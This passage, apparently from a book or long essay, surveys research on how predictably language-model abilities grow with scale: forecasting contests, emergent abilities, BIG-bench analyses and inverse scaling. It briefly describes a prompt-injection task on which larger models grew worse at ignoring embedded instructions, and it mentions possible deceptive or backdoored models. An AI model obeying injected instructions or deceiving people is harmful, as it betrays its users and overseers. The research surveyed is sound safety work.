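OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Suppose a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins. The bet was still a bad one, because its expected value was a loss of $88. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the worked examples in the prompt include only bets whose outcome matched their expected value. A model can therefore learn to judge bets by their outcome, even though the examples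 are correct. Scores fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extrapolated the decline would have been wrong about the direction of change.

### Averages and single tasks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used a much larger set of models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023). The set included 36 model sizes from 11 families and spanned five orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI tested its forecasts by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of the models with higher loss, then comparing the curve with the held-out scores of the models with the lowest loss.

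Forecasts of average scores on MMLU and on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points when they covered a tenfold increase in compute. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further, and the curves worked only if the weaker models had already made some progress. Accuracy varied far more on single tasks. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors. The single-task forecasts were still clearly better than chance or a simple average.

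This suggests that some of the unpredictability in earlier studies came from looking at few models. But the back-test was easier than a real forecast, because Epoch AI already knew the general shape of the scores when it chose its curve and could place each model by its published size and training data.

Multiple-choice tasks were among the hardest to predict, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives one reason. A model gets such a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, so its score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong option's rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A forecast therefore has to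 track the probability of every option.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing results to see how often task performance scales predictably with loss. They found that it did in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. This does not contradict Epoch AI's finding about averages, since errors on individual tasks can cancel out. But the 39% figure is more relevant to anyone worried about one particular dangerous ability.

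Some researchers have tried to fit the irregular curves instead of avoiding them. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws, with a gradual or sharp passage from one to the next. With a single break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x the scale. The constant a is the floor, d is the scale of the break, where the curve changes direction, and f sets how gradual the change is. On logarithmic axes, the error above the floor falls with slope c₀ well before the break and with slope c₀ + c₁ well after it. The formula can describe a task that stays flat and then improves quickly. Fitting the formula cannot locate a sharp break if all the data lie well before the break, because the part of the formula that contains d is then almost exactly 1, and many values of d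 fit equally well.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues built a neural network that forecasts task scores without a formula of this kind. But it needs a record of the progress of the model being trained, so it is more useful for tracking a training run than for deciding whether to start one.

### Forecasts with a date

Other forecasts predict how good the best system will be on a given date. They have to account for growth in compute, new training methods and company decisions, so they are harder to get right, but they are closer to what governments need to know.

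In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest with prizes for accurate forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Two were MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The third tested image recognition on pictures altered to fool the system, and the fourth tested recognition of actions in videos. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

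| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt had thought bold, and a system reached that level three years early. Both the MATH and the MMLU results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

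The contest website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but it does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid a group of experienced forecasters, who faced no such limit, to predict future MATH scores, and the 2022 result was already around their 75th percentile for 2026.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. Had they fallen due a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva also differed from earlier systems in more than size, because Google had trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The jump on MATH is therefore poor evidence that scores respond abruptly to compute, though it is good evidence that they can change abruptly over time, even when skilled people are paid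 to predict them.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range predicted by the contest's paid forecasters. In another tournament, experienced general forecasters had at first given only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they didn't know about Minerva.

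Steinhardt had tried to list the improvements that might raise each score. He named most of the important ones but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. His success suggests that people who study the methods in use can forecast benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead, but two forecasts are a small sample.

More recent results are also mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of forecasts made that January, reports that one of them already looked too cautious by early March. That forecast was about the longest software tasks an AI system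 can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person.

### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 167. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024.

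Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve, rose much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50% at its release in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*), and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra by 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At its usual rate, the Epoch index would have risen by only about seven points in those months.

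Both trends are measured over calendar time, not compute. The models that set the records came from different companies and differed in training methods as well as size. The index's steady rise therefore does not show that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that the ability appeared suddenly at a particular scale.

The score also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the information it receives. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing long inputs.

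## Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability and surprise

GPT-3's average scores rose steadily with model size, but a few of its abilities, such as three-digit addition, seemed to appear suddenly. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that this combination is typical of large generative models and explains much about how companies build and release them. Loss falls predictably as developers spend more on training, which encourages them to build larger models quickly. But nobody can predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do, which makes it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing it.

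Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that others had already made most of their individual points. Their contribution was to combine these points, using published results from other laboratories, two small experiments of their own and an argument about incentives.

### Four features of large models

The paper attributes four features to large generative models:

1. General performance, meaning loss and average scores on other tasks, improves smoothly with scale.
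2. Specific abilities can appear abruptly as models grow.
3. Inputs are open-ended. People can ask a model about anything, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to try the right input.
4. Outputs are open-ended. Even for a fixed question, it is hard to predict or control what the model will write.

Open-ended inputs would cause problems even if every ability grew smoothly. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for example, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. To illustrate open-ended outputs, Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's AI assistant to say something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems, and got details wrong about IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

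### One task as a slice of the whole

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of every kind of text, and any one task involves only "a tiny slice" of them. Performance on that task can therefore change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. This is the reasoning behind the comparison with weather, where single days vary much more than seasonal averages.

A large gain in one ability can have very little effect on a model's average loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.0000045. Under the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by between 0.2 and 0.3. A fall of 0.2 would require more than 40,000 new abilities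 of this kind.

The argument shows that sudden gains are compatible with a smooth loss curve, but not that any particular gain will be sudden. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why abrupt gains happen. The comparison with weather also understates the problem, because forecasters have long records of July weather, while nobody has such a record for the abilities of a model larger than any yet built.

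### Gopher and Google's programming models

Besides GPT-3's addition scores, the paper gives two published examples of abrupt gains. One comes from DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which describes Gopher and five smaller models trained on the same amount of text. The models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.

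The second-largest model had 7.1 billion parameters, so DeepMind had no results across a 39-fold range of sizes. The score may have jumped somewhere in that range or climbed steadily through it.

MMLU is also an odd example of a narrow ability, because its score is an average over 57 subjects. Rae and colleagues report that Gopher beat the smaller models on 55 of them. Between the two largest models, accuracy rose from 27% to 71% in college biology and from 29% to 66% in astronomy. The comparison with weather would not lead one to expect so many subjects to improve together.

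The test's format may be part of the explanation. DeepMind took the letter from (A) to (D) that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that could not match the letters to the answers would score near chance in every subject, however much of the material it had learned.

Nor did a high score require 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the much smaller Chinchilla scored 67.6%.

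The other example comes from Google's *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), which describes tests of models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters on short Python programming problems. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size from 68 billion parameters. The share had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

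This locates the change more precisely than the Gopher results do, but the next smaller model had only 8 billion parameters, so the upper part of the curve has only three points. The Google researchers also counted the problems that a model solved at least once in 80 attempts, and this count rose steadily. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem, its chance of at least one success in 80 is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. The count can therefore show early progress that barely changes the share of working programs.

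A flat performance curve does not show whether scale will never produce an ability or has not produced it yet. Gopher did no better than smaller models at abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, and Rae and colleagues concluded that larger models were unlikely to come to understand these subjects spontaneously. About six months later, Minerva solved half of the problems in the MATH benchmark, though it had extra training on mathematical text.

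### An experiment on predicting reoffending

Ganguli and colleagues ran their first experiment to show that a model can have a harmful ability that nobody has thought to look for. They chose the task of predicting whether an arrested person will commit another crime, which they believed nobody should use a language model to do.

The data came from the news organisation ProPublica and covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each record included whether the person had reoffended and a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of a new offence within two years. The researchers turned each record into a short description of the defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal history. The prompt gave 50 randomly chosen examples with their outcomes, then asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The researchers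 compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They ran the test with and without the defendant's race in the description, on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" reports accuracy and a false-positive ratio. A false positive is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not. The ratio is the false-positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants, so a value of 1 means the rates are equal.

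| System | Accuracy | False-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52 billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |

An accuracy of 63% is less impressive than its closeness to COMPAS suggests. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reported accuracies on the same data of 64% for members of the public, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model.

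The ratio is harder to interpret. With race included, the model's false-positive rates were 30% for Black and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. The model therefore made fewer such errors in both groups, even though the gap between the groups was proportionally larger. (The two rates for the model actually imply a ratio of about 2.4, not 2.21.)

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also reports critics' objection that false-positive rates mean little without each group's actual rate of reoffending. If one group has a higher recorded rate, even a predictor that ignores race may flag more of its members, including more who do not go on to reoffend. But this cannot explain why the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.21, because both versions of the test used the same defendants and changed only the mention of race. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive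 Models* (2024) later found that language models overpredicted reoffending more than people or COMPAS did, and by amounts that varied with race.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that similar "abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other settings, but their own results look gradual. Accuracy rose with model size, and the false-positive ratio rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. The ability was surprising because nobody had tested for it, and it came partly from the 50 solved examples in the prompt.

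### An experiment on predicting film ratings

The second experiment, in an appendix, tested whether a smooth trend could be used to forecast a model's commercial value. Ganguli and colleagues used MovieLens 1M, a set of a million ratings from 1 to 5 that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. They held back 10,000 ratings and had language models predict them.

Each prompt gave a user's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 of their earlier ratings, then named another film and stopped just before its rating. The researchers averaged the ratings from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gave 10% to a rating of 2, 20% to 3, 40% to 4 and 30% to 5 would predict 3.9. They measured the error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

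| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Average rating for each film | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error fell smoothly as the models grew. The smallest model did worse than guessing each film's average rating, and the largest did slightly better. Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system, about 15,000 times as many as their 52 billion-parameter model. They concluded that nobody was likely to use language models commercially in this way for several years, although a better method could change the forecast.

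Some of the improvement may have come from memorisation. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites evidence that Meta's LLaMA models and OpenAI's models have memorised parts of MovieLens 1M. According to figures cited in *GLoSS* (2025), a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters had memorised 5.82% of the data and one with 405 billion had memorised 12.9%. If Anthropic's models had also seen the ratings in training, their error would have fallen partly because of better recall, and the trend would be a poor guide to how well they could predict ratings of new films.

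### Toxic text

Besides the biased predictions of reoffending, Ganguli and colleagues measured one other harm, toxic text, which also grew gradually. They gave models of several sizes 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), and collected 25 continuations of each. A separate program scored the continuations for toxicity. After adjusting for whether the prompt was toxic, they found that the scores rose smoothly and significantly with model size.

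"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" adds that DeepMind had seen a very similar trend, but the two results only partly match. Rae and colleagues found that larger models continued toxic prompts with more toxic text, though this levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. Larger models may therefore mainly be better at matching the tone of a prompt. Anthropic's analysis could not test this because it estimated a single effect of size for toxic and harmless prompts together.

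Either way, a laboratory could have measured the trend on small models and extrapolated it to larger ones. Smooth scaling does not prevent harm if a harmful property is what grows smoothly, and a laboratory cannot detect that growth from a falling loss.

### Predictable investment, unpredictable release

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. Many speculative research projects need an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain return. With a scaling law, a developer can estimate the cost of reaching a given loss, and can also estimate the return if something valuable improves smoothly as loss falls. For example, a search company may not know which queries a better model will help with, but its revenue depends on average performance across all queries.

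Scaling laws also make developing models less risky. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer knows to look for a bug. Developers can use the laws to check whether a new method still helps at large scale, or helps no more than making the model 10% bigger.

Besides the economic motive, organisations have two other reasons to build large models. The models are useful for scientific research, both on AI itself and in fields such as health care and education. They also bring prestige, which helps an organisation recruit scarce researchers, sell other services or support national pride. Against these motives, Ganguli and colleagues list the cost of training, the shortage of skilled engineers, unsolved safety problems and the absence of standards for safe release. They expected the motives to outweigh these obstacles, and predicted that more organisations would build and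 release large models despite the potential for harm.

A timeline in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (Ganguli et al., 2022) shows how quickly other organisations followed GPT-3. By January 2022, companies in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain had developed nine more models with over 100 billion parameters. The largest freely downloadable models had about 20 billion, so academic researchers mostly had to study larger ones through interfaces that companies controlled.

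This record fits the argument, but it does not show that scaling laws were the reason, since companies might have copied GPT-3 simply because it was impressive. The claim about returns is weaker than the claim about costs, because it holds only where loss predicts something that customers will pay for. The film experiment is the paper's only worked forecast of this kind, and its result was a reason not to spend the money.

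Still, the paper describes a real imbalance. A developer can justify the cost of a training run by the average improvement it expects, before anyone knows which specific abilities the model will have. Many of the harmful abilities may be discovered only after release.

### Sudden abilities and late discoveries

The paper groups two different problems under "surprise". An ability may be absent from smaller models and appear suddenly in a larger one, as GPT-3's addition seemed to. Or it may have grown gradually for years without anyone testing for it, as with predicting reoffending. The two are easy to confuse. If Anthropic had tested only its 52-billion-parameter model on the COMPAS data, the ability to predict reoffending would have looked new.

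When people discover an ability late, the remedy is to search existing models more thoroughly, and most of the paper's proposals would help with this. Ganguli and colleagues recommend more "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and rewards for outsiders who find faults. They also want tools that search across many prompts for unknown abilities, and government funding for academics' computing power so that more people can study large models. They note that training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly one to ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion.

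Testing today's model cannot reveal an ability that only the next one will have. A laboratory worried about sudden abilities needs either a way to forecast them or smaller steps between models, with tests at each step. Testing a Gopher model with 40 billion parameters, for instance, would have shown whether MMLU scores were already rising at that size. Outside oversight could help with both problems. The paper suggests giving representatives of civil society seats on company boards and having governments monitor what deployed systems can do.

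Ganguli and colleagues also propose studying abrupt jumps systematically to find out how often they happen, on what kinds of task, why, and whether any signs precede them. They suggest mechanistic interpretability as one approach, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Their impression, which they describe as anecdotal, is that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

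## Surveys of many models: the 2022 reports of emergent abilities

Two publications in June 2022 offered more systematic evidence of how often abilities jump as models grow. Wei and colleagues surveyed results from several families of language models (sets of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes) and collected cases in which scores stayed near chance and then rose. The BIG-bench paper reported results on more than 200 tasks, which made it possible to count how many jumped.

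### Two claims in one definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models."

The conclusion about forecasting does not follow from the definition, because an ability can meet a definition based on test results and still be predictable. If every model up to a certain size scores 0% on a task, extrapolating from those scores gives 0% for the next larger model. But other measurements of the same small models may give some warning. OpenAI, for example, forecast GPT-4's programming scores from the rare successes of smaller models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, though they doubt that it fully explains the jumps.

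Like Ganguli and colleagues, they add that developers probably don't know the full range of tasks a model can do.

### Where the thresholds lay

Wei and colleagues used published scores for their survey and trained no new models. They plotted the scores of GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and two Google model families, LaMDA and PaLM, against training compute. For each ability, they recorded the compute of the smallest model that clearly beat chance. The table gives some of their examples.

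| Ability | Smallest successful model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA, 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

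LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to succeed at the same arithmetic, so the compute threshold for an ability depends on the model family as well as the task.

Word in Context is the clearest case of a failure that misled researchers. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example, and neither did Chinchilla. Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. Within two years, PaLM succeeded by scaling up a left-to-right design. Its score rose sharply between the 62 billion-parameter version, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, and the 540 billion-parameter version, which took about eight times as much.

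Wei and colleagues also count a method of using models as emergent if it only helps large ones. One such method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before it answers. On mathematical word problems, this improved on ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that, with this method, the largest PaLM model solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that children aged 9 to 12 solve 60% on average.

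In early results, training models to follow written instructions showed a similar pattern. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 68 billion.

A laboratory that tried either method on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. For the same reason, safety testers who choose their methods by what works on small models may underestimate what a large model can do.

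### Counting jumps in BIG-bench

BIG-bench has 204 tasks from about 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine. Srivastava and colleagues published it in 2022 and described each task's results with two measures, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) explains that linearity measures how reliably scores improve with scale, and breakthroughness measures how far success depends on a model exceeding a critical size.

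A later analysis of BIG-bench measured jumps by dividing the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the median difference in score between models of neighbouring sizes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. Four models that covered the same range in equal steps would get 3, but ten would get 9, more than the four models with the obvious jump. The measure is therefore of little use for comparing families with very different numbers of models.

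Srivastava and colleagues found that the tasks on which models improved gradually often relied on knowledge or memorisation. Two of the most linear tasks were answering questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, and converting words from one grammatical form to another. Breakthroughs were more common on tasks with several steps and on tasks whose scoring gave no credit for near misses. Tasks with breakthroughs included a modified form of arithmetic and identifying figures of speech.

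Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves. The lists in their appendix give these totals:

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Near chance until a GPT-3 or LaMDA model succeeded | 25 | 12% |
| Near chance until a PaLM model succeeded | 42 | 20% |
| Near chance for every model | 45 | 21% |
| Other patterns, or too little data | 40 | 19% |

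About a third of the tasks were emergent by this standard, slightly more than the share that improved smoothly. On 42 tasks, a fifth of the total, a PaLM model was the first to succeed. The 62 billion-parameter version had already beaten chance on 14 of these, so success apparently came only with the largest model on the other 28, or 13% of all tasks.

PaLM's average score on BIG-bench rose smoothly despite these jumps, which is direct evidence that a smooth average can hide many sudden changes. Narang and Chowdhery averaged its results over 58 BIG-bench tasks (not the same 58 as in the table) on which Gopher and Chinchilla had also been tested. The average rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model's size was multiplied by a given factor, as it had for earlier models. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2022) found that PaLM's average on the older benchmarks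 from the GPT-3 paper was right on his earlier trend, with some groups of tasks above the trend and others below, though he gave the average little weight.

The type of task was little help in predicting where a jump would occur. Wei and colleagues grouped tasks by the keywords their contributors had attached. The share of emergent tasks was highest for analogical reasoning, distinguishing the senses of a word, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was relatively low for arithmetic and mathematics, although arithmetic had supplied the best-known example of emergence. On MMLU, the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models improved most over the next smaller ones in the humanities and social sciences, and least in science and mathematics.

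They considered the 45 tasks on which every model failed prime candidates for future emergence. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% on it. A flat curve was clearly a poor reason to rule the ability out, though the score doesn't show that scale alone was enough, because developers have changed much more than scale since 2022.

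### Predicting the jumps from past results

Ye and colleagues tested whether BIG-bench results were predictable. They collected 56,143 results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in scores on a randomly held-out set of results. The figure was 94% for emergent tasks and 95% for the rest.

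Modified arithmetic, one of the standard examples of a breakthrough, was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that their network had learned that scores on this task jump from the results of other models, or of the same model with a different prompt. This helps to fill gaps in a table of results, but it is of little use for predicting an ability that no model has shown yet. When the researchers removed all the results of certain model families on certain tasks, the share of variation explained fell to 86%, and in similar tests the network predicted some jumps that did not occur. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones.

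The essay *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* reports a less encouraging result from a simpler test. It checks whether the tasks that improved most between a small model and one with 7 billion parameters also improved most between that model and Gopher. The correlation between the two gains was about zero for both BIG-bench and MMLU, and also for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

The two findings are compatible, because predicting a score is easier than predicting a gain. Some tasks are much harder than others for every model, and a predictor that has learned this will get many scores nearly right. The zero correlations may also understate how well past gains predict later ones. If the middle model does well on a task by luck, the gain from the smaller model looks too large and the gain to the larger model too small, which pushes the correlation down.

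### Trends that reverse

Scores that fall with scale can mislead a forecaster, as can a flat curve that later rises. Scores fell on Hindsight Neglect and the other winning tasks from the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on their tasks. The organisers then tested other model families, including unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win with a quirk of one company's models. The models covered five orders of magnitude in training compute.

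The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes of $5,000. None of the entries met their criteria for the larger prizes. People found the winning tasks easy, and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the models' decline:

- **Strong memories of training text.** One task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.
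- **Imitation of human errors.** On a task in formal logic, the model had to infer that a claim is false because something it implies is false.
- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** One set of questions inserted "not" after "is", which reversed the correct answer. A model that ignored the negation would answer the original question.
- **Misleading worked examples.** Hindsight Neglect, the betting task, belongs here.

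On these tasks, performance got worse as loss fell. The contest does not measure how common such tasks are, because entrants were looking for them. In Wei and colleagues' lists of BIG-bench tasks, only 5 of the 210 got worse with scale, and most of those 5 tested for social bias.

Several of the declines reversed when Google researchers tested winning tasks on PaLM, which had more training compute than the models in the contest. This pattern, in which scores fall and then recover with scale, is called U-shaped scaling. Someone who had extrapolated the declines would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would fail at these tasks.

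Another winning task, on prompt injection, showed the opposite pattern, which is more worrying for safety. In prompt injection, text that a model is meant to process contains instructions that it should ignore. As model size increased, models first got better at ignoring these instructions, then got worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to be safer against these attacks.

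### How much the curves can show

Most of the families in the survey had few models at the largest scales, where many of the jumps occurred. The table's last column gives the ratio of training compute between each family's two largest models, calculated from the figures of Wei and colleagues.

| Family | Models in the survey | Compute ratio of the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 14 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 5 |
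| Gopher | 4 | 43 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 66 |
| PaLM | 3 | 9 |

As with Gopher's MMLU score, an ability may have appeared at any size between the first model that succeeded and the next smaller one. Apart from BIG-bench, the survey lists nine thresholds for few-shot prompting, seven of them at the largest model in the family. In those seven cases, there was no larger model with which to confirm the rise or measure how steeply it continued. LaMDA's curves are better evidence because they include more models, spaced more closely in size.

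Some tests were also very short. One task on logical arguments had only 32 questions, so a model that gets half the answers right on average can easily score 9 percentage points higher or lower by chance.

Wei and colleagues chose their main examples because the curves were striking, so they cannot show how common jumps are. The team partly addressed this by sorting all the tasks in BIG-bench. Two of them judged the curves by eye and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed, but they acknowledge that "near-random" is subjective. For instance, they classed a periodic table task as smooth, while Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-bench researchers had found high breakthroughness on it. BIG-bench is also not a representative sample of useful or dangerous abilities, because contributors chose what to submit.

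Berti and colleagues describe a much larger 2025 study by Sun and Wang, which analysed two collections of publicly available models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. Scores changed gradually with size, and on some tests they eventually declined. This is good evidence about the typical model of a given size, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family of models, because the average over many families will still rise gradually if each one improves suddenly at a different size.

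Each point on a curve in the 2022 survey also came from a single training run. Berti and colleagues report that in 2026 Zhao and colleagues trained between 200 and 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying only the random starting conditions. Near the critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a curve drawn from one run at each size could look either sudden or gradual. If large models behave in the same way, a laboratory might be able to forecast the probability that its next model will have an ability, but not whether it actually will.

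### Thresholds that move

Even a precisely measured threshold may not hold for later models. Wei and colleagues point out that the 62 billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, had not. This version of PaLM used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA.

Nobody has isolated the reason, because retraining such large models with one difference at a time would cost too much. PaLM's training text contained more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, which may have helped. Google also switched to giving each digit of a number its own token, which Narang and Chowdhery suspect contributed to PaLM's arithmetic results.

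In a second example, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) started from the same model, PaLM, and briefly continued its training with a different objective, in which it also learned to restore missing pieces of text. The model was tested on 21 difficult BIG-bench tasks, chosen because PaLM's scores had jumped at the largest size or were still near chance. The average score rose from 64.3% to 67.7%. On one task, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, the score rose from 55.3% to 67%, where guessing gives about 50%. Wei and colleagues had listed that task among those that no model could do. On another task, ordering items logically, the score fell from 92.3% to 86.5%.

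The threshold for following instructions fell even further. In Google's first results, the training method seemed to require a model with about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion, using a different model design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3 billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

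A model size that is too small for a dangerous ability under one year's methods may therefore be large enough under the next year's. A developer could also give an existing model a new ability with very little extra training. A rule that required safety tests only above a fixed amount of compute would gradually miss more of the models with dangerous abilities.

### What the survey said about risk

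Wei and colleagues argue that if abilities can appear without anyone training for them, risks can too. They mention models that inadvertently deceive people, contain hidden vulnerabilities planted by an attacker, or help produce harmful content. These are possibilities for future systems, and the survey contains no example of a severe danger absent in small models and present in large ones.

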